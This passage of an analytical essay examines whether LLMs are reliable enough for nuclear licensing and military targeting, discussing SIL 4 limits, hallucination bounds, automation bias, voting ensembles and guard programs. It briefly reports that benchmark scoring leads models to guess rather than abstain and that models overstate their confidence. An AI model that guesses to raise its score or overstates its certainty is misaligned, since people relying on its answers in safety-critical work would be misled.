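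Guerra and Khlaaf use a much looser standard than SIL 4. They give a figure of 95–99% for nuclear systems, without a source. This allows a failure rate of 1–5%, which is 100 to 500 times the SIL 4 limit. The protection system at Sizewell B was limited to one failure in ten million demands, which is at least 100,000 times stricter than their figure. A figure of 95–99% might suit a single component that has several backups.

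Using this range as a threshold also weakens the argument. The comparison was persuasive when the LLM scores were below 50%, but the top scores on Humanity's First Exam now fall inside the range. Those scores don't qualify an LLM for nuclear work, because counting mugs doesn't test nuclear engineering. But the argument needs a stricter limit and a test that resembles the work.

### Can hallucinations be eliminated?

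If some hallucinations were unavoidable, better scores might never close the gap. Guerra and Khlaaf say that OpenAI has conceded that some are. They cite a Computerworld article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws", which is about a paper by three OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech. That paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues against the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and one passage is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

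A base model is what developers have after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model will make errors even if every sentence in that text is true. They compare producing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, and find that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ.

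The misjudgement rate is the share of statements the model would misclassify if it judged an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The third term is tiny for a question like someone's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and the first stage of training reduces it towards zero. The model will then inevitably make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

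Developers can, however, teach a base model to say "I don't know" in the second stage of training. This moves its output away from the training text and makes δ large, so the bound no longer guarantees errors. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial proof that hallucinations are avoidable, since a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The proof of the bound also doesn't depend on neural networks, so it can't support Guerra and Khlaaf's statement that hallucinations persist because of the networks' inherent nature.

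Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after the second stage largely because of how developers score models. Most tests score a wrong answer no lower than a blank, so guessing can only help. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated percentage sure, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), so a guess raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90%, and would be 9,999 at 99.99%, the level needed for SIL 4.

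No model in the 2024 SimpleQA test would have earned a positive score even with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. Wei and colleagues also found that the models consistently overstated their confidence. To decline the right questions, a model has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. At SIL 4, it would have to distinguish an answer with a 99.99% chance of being correct from one with a 99.9% chance.

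Kalai and colleagues don't promise a model that is always right, either. They list other sources of error, including problems too hard for any computer, questions unlike the training data, and falsehoods copied from it. Giving a model a search engine helps with missing facts but may not help with miscalculation. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3. A later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out and got it right, so at least some of these errors can also be fixed.

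Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, but the title of another paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), says they are. Even inevitable errors can meet a safety limit if they are rare enough.

Declining to answer is more useful in some tasks than in others. If an LLM drafting a licence application leaves a blank where it is unsure, an engineer has to fill it in, which mainly takes extra time. A reactor's protection system has to act when the pressure rises, and if it abstains instead, it has failed on demand.

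## Whether human review, redundancy or comparison with people answers the argument

Most plans for using an LLM where lives are at stake include a person or other equipment to stop the model's mistakes from causing harm. Such a system could in principle meet a reliability standard that the model alone misses by a wide margin. Another reply is that some mistakes will get through, but people might make more of them.

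### Human review

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave the standard assurance in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". How much this reduces the risk depends on the share of the model's errors that the humans catch. If a model is wrong 3% of the time and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 0.3% of its outputs are still wrong after review. To meet the SIL 4 limit with that model, the reviewer could miss only one error in 300, assuming that every error is dangerous.

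Khlaaf doubts that people can check a model's answers. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, she said that when a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody could sift through them all to see whether its answer is wrong. She also told PBS that automation bias persists even when the law requires people to check.

Experiments on automation bias support her, though they don't show that reviewers accept everything. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects the results. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. In studies of clinicians, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of consultations with an automated aid. When researchers gave trainee doctors deliberately inaccurate readings of heart traces, the trainees' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, far less than it would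 have if they had accepted every reading.

In a randomised study across 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Giving clinicians explanations of the biased advice hardly helped. In a simulator, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, though they had said they would never do so. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews who trusted their system's classifications shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

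Stein sees this as a problem with people and organisations more than with models. A better model may not fix it, and could even let more errors through, because people check a tool less as it becomes more reliable. If a model's error rate falls from 3% to 1% but its reviewers go from catching 90% of errors to catching half, the share of outputs with an uncaught error rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Those catch rates are only illustrative.

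### Review in nuclear licensing

A nuclear regulator has advantages that a pilot lacks. Reviewers have months to assess an application, several teams look at it, and staff have to justify their decisions in writing. Stein acknowledges these advantages, but he cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. He also warns that staff who stop doing routine checks may lose the skill to do them.

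Guerra and Khlaaf argue that human review would cancel the savings from using an LLM to write licence applications. An LLM can write an application that looks compliant but misreads a regulation or a dose limit, and they say that checking such text closely enough would probably take longer than writing it. They cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Those tools are now well out of date, but programmers can also test code by running it, which nobody can do with a licence application.

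The NASA review they cite is better evidence, but for a narrower claim. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found 14 works on using LLMs to write or criticise the kind of argument used in safety cases. Only eight described testing whether this works. Some of these tested a model on notation that online manuals explain. Others asked a model to reproduce what human experts had written. In one of them, an LLM fully matched more than half of the defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that people had found for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

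Graydon and Lehman were not convinced by the examples, which the models might have seen in training and which were far smaller than a real certification file. They found no good evidence that the tools work, and saw reasons to think the tools might reduce safety or fail to save money. They also pointed out that supervising a machine is a different task from writing, and that nobody knows how well people supervise.

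That last point also weakens Guerra and Khlaaf's case. They report from the same review that no study had measured the relative costs of different ways to produce these arguments, or how automation affects the people who supervise it. Their claim that checking would take longer than writing is therefore only a reasonable guess.

The nuclear industry is using AI despite Khlaaf's argument. The US Department of Energy and its partners used an AI tool to turn a safety analysis into licensing documents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*, the tool did in one day what normally takes weeks. The partners still planned to benchmark the documents against the NRC's standards.

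The NRC also uses AI. One of its AI officials said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham's (2026) *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. It is hard to know how much of the reduction is due to AI, because the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that administrative changes, such as reviewing parts of an application in parallel, had already cut up to eight months from construction permit reviews.

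Faster drafting also doesn't settle the dispute, because it could produce more errors or fewer. Pressure for speed could reduce the advantages that Stein describes. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts the seven years and $500 million that one reactor design took around 2020 with the 18 months that a presidential order now allows.

Other uses are easier to defend. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant that helps plant staff search huge collections of documents. Its chief executive told Axios that AI should help workers do more and never replace them (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted. An engineer can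 open and read the records a search returns, so a wrong result is fairly easy to spot, but a relevant record that the search misses is harder to notice.

### Review in targeting

Military reviewers have much less time. The mistranslation of "payment" as "payload" counts in favour of human review, since someone caught it. A reviewer who knows Arabic could catch it by checking the original message. But a mistake that nobody notices is unlikely to make the news, so this case can't show how many others got through.

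Khlaaf told PBS that the military claims a cell of 20 people can replace an operation that once took 2,000. At the hoped-for rate of 1,000 targets an hour, each of the 20 would have 72 seconds per target if they divided the targets equally and one person reviewed each. An essay by chorrocks, *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, relays an Israeli officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system suggested.

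Khlaaf calls the line between autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets "superficial in practice". She is probably right when reviewers have 20 seconds per target, because nobody can re-examine the evidence in that time. But this is an objection to the pace of review, and a commander who allowed an hour for each target and gave the reviewer the original intelligence would get a much more useful check.

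### Voting, chains and monitors

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. With language models, one way to do this is to have three models answer the same yes-or-no question and take the majority answer. If each model is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For models that are wrong 3% of the time, that is about 0.26%. If they are wrong 50% of the time, voting doesn't change the error rate, so it wouldn't help the models in Khlaaf's coin-flip comparison. Above 50%, voting raises it.

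The table shows how often the majority would be wrong if each model had a 3% error rate and all the models shared some of their errors.

| Models voting | No errors in common | A tenth in common | Half in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

In theory, seven independent models would meet the SIL 4 limit. But if the models share even a tenth of their errors, adding more cannot bring the error rate below 0.3%.

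Different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The NRC planned to expand its use of AI in licensing and inspections in 2026. If an applicant drafts nuclear licensing documents with one LLM and the NRC reviews them with another, the second may miss the first one's errors.

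Putting models in sequence, as militaries do in the kill chain, reduces reliability, which is the opposite of voting's effect. If a chain has six stages that each work 90% of the time, and all six have to be right, it succeeds only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. Khlaaf and West describe one such stage, an Israeli algorithm that used the phones connected to nearby cell towers to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. An error like that could make a strike look acceptable even if every other stage worked.

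The 53% figure holds only if no stage corrects another's errors. With three independent models voting at each stage, the chain would succeed about 84% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their version takes 1,048,575 moves, so even an error rate of one in a million per move would ruin about two attempts in three. They asked the model for each move separately, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. The system made every move correctly.

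So errors don't have to accumulate when LLMs do long tasks. But Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, each move had one right answer, and the prompt contained all the information needed to find it. Intelligence work rarely meets those conditions. If a file wrongly lists a school as a barracks, every copy of the model may vote that the building is a barracks.

A monitor can avoid shared errors because it doesn't have to be an AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers can't understand AI components well enough to rely on them, and should surround them with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. Suppose an LLM suggests pump settings, and a short program rejects any that would push the pressure too high. If 3% of the suggestions are dangerous and the program misses one in every 10,000 dangerous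 suggestions, about three suggestions in a million will be both dangerous and accepted, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated.

This design avoids Khlaaf's conclusion even if her claims about LLMs are true, because the guard provides the safety. It works only where a simple program can recognise danger. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, and may need machine learning for that. Similarly, no short program can tell whether a building is a school, or whether a licence application relies on a misreading of a regulation, so guards help least with the two uses that Khlaaf criticises most.

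An LLM could also be limited to giving advice. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of LLMs in safety-critical engineering by how much autonomy the model has, how much its output matters, and how observable that output is. They conclude that LLMs can be very useful as support tools but bring serious risks without safeguards, and they warn against both rejecting LLMs without good reason and relying on them too much. Advice is fairly safe when the user can judge it independently, as a pilot can with a suggested cruising altitude. If the user can't, limiting the LLM to advice offers little protection, for the same reasons that human review often fails.

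### Comparison with people

The replies so far are based on the premise that a system should meet an absolute limit, but the people who do these jobs now may not meet it either. If a machine would cause fewer deaths than they do, keeping it out would lead to more deaths.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) offers some evidence from medicine. It describes a study in *Science* in which the company's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The system's 17% error rate on the very hard cases would fail even SIL 1, but the physicians' error rate was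 64%.

This evidence is not enough to justify replacing doctors with MAI-DxO, because the patients were simulated, a real hospital might send the hardest cases to specialists, and Microsoft was assessing its own product. Counting correct diagnoses also doesn't measure how much harm each wrong one would do. Still, the gap is large enough that a hospital would need a better reason to ignore such a system than its failure to meet a limit written for shutdown equipment.

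Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported a finding by Waymo, the driverless taxi company, that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles on real roads. Waymo made this assessment itself. A driverless car is also closer to the task-specific AI that Khlaaf prefers than to a chatbot, so its safety record is weak evidence about LLMs. The finding does show that a comparison with people can measure harm directly.

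Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They note that research on risk has not usually compared technology with human error, because people could not do the work of systems such as nuclear plants. They argue that safety is about the harm a system causes while pursuing its purpose, not about how well it achieves that purpose. They add that AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones, and that misleading comparisons with human drivers have served to excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

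The argument about nuclear plants doesn't apply to diagnosis, translation or driving, which people already do. The distinction between purpose and harm is a good reason to be wary of Microsoft's scores, but not of Waymo's, which count injuries. *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, by Ben Van Roo, cites an estimate by Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, a critic of Tesla's data. After adjusting for the age of the cars and the type of road, Koopman estimated that Tesla's self-driving software is about 1.8 times as safe as a human driver. His adjustment suggests that misleading comparisons can be corrected.

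Their point about unfamiliar failures is the most persuasive. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Copies of a model can also all fail in the same way. The mistakes of 1,000 doctors are mostly scattered, but a single flaw in a model used by 1,000 hospitals could harm patients in all of them on the same day. Khlaaf and West distinguish the risk to an individual from the risk of one event that kills many people, and a system could reduce the first while increasing the second.

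This justifies holding AI to a considerably higher standard than people, but it doesn't justify leaving people out of the comparison. Even Starr, whose approach Khlaaf and West defend, based his upper limit on the risks people accept in everyday life.

The comparison should include other alternatives. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if LLMs can learn common patterns of faulty argument, engineers might give people a checklist of those patterns instead. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) argues that engineers should justify using AI for now, but expects that in future they will have to justify not using it.

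### Could AI reduce civilian deaths?

Van Roo applies the comparison with people to targeting. In February 2026 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing around 170 people, and preliminary investigations found the US responsible. Khlaaf says it is unclear whether AI was involved. Van Roo thinks the likely cause was an old record that still listed the building as military. He argues that an LLM could have flagged the mistake by comparing the record with recent satellite images and local news, and says the military was not using Claude for this task.

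Van Roo has a commercial interest in this, because he co-founded Yurts, now Legion Intelligence, which sells AI software to the US military. Central Command, which says AI helps its leaders make smarter decisions, is defending its own operations. Palantir and Anthropic, whose products the military uses for targeting, also stand to gain.

His proposal is still easier to defend than using an LLM to choose targets. A checker that can only delay a strike could save lives even if it missed half of the bad targets. The main danger is that officers would check less carefully when the model raised no alarm.

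His estimate of the benefit is much weaker. He assumes that 3–5% of targeting decisions harm civilians, and that an LLM would improve accuracy by 5–8%, a figure he estimated himself. That would mean about two to four fewer incidents per 1,000 decisions. A 9% increase in strikes from faster targeting would cancel even the 8% improvement. Van Roo accepts that the number of strikes might rise, and wants someone to measure the total effect. Khlaaf is more pessimistic. She told PBS that the companies are really selling speed, and that the result could be "a high tech version of carpet bombing".

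Van Roo suggests running old targeting files with and without an LLM and comparing the errors. Learning from actual strikes would be harder. A US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, including one that killed a 20-year-old student in Iraq in 2024. Khlaaf says it would be trivial to add a feature that records whether a recommendation came from AI.
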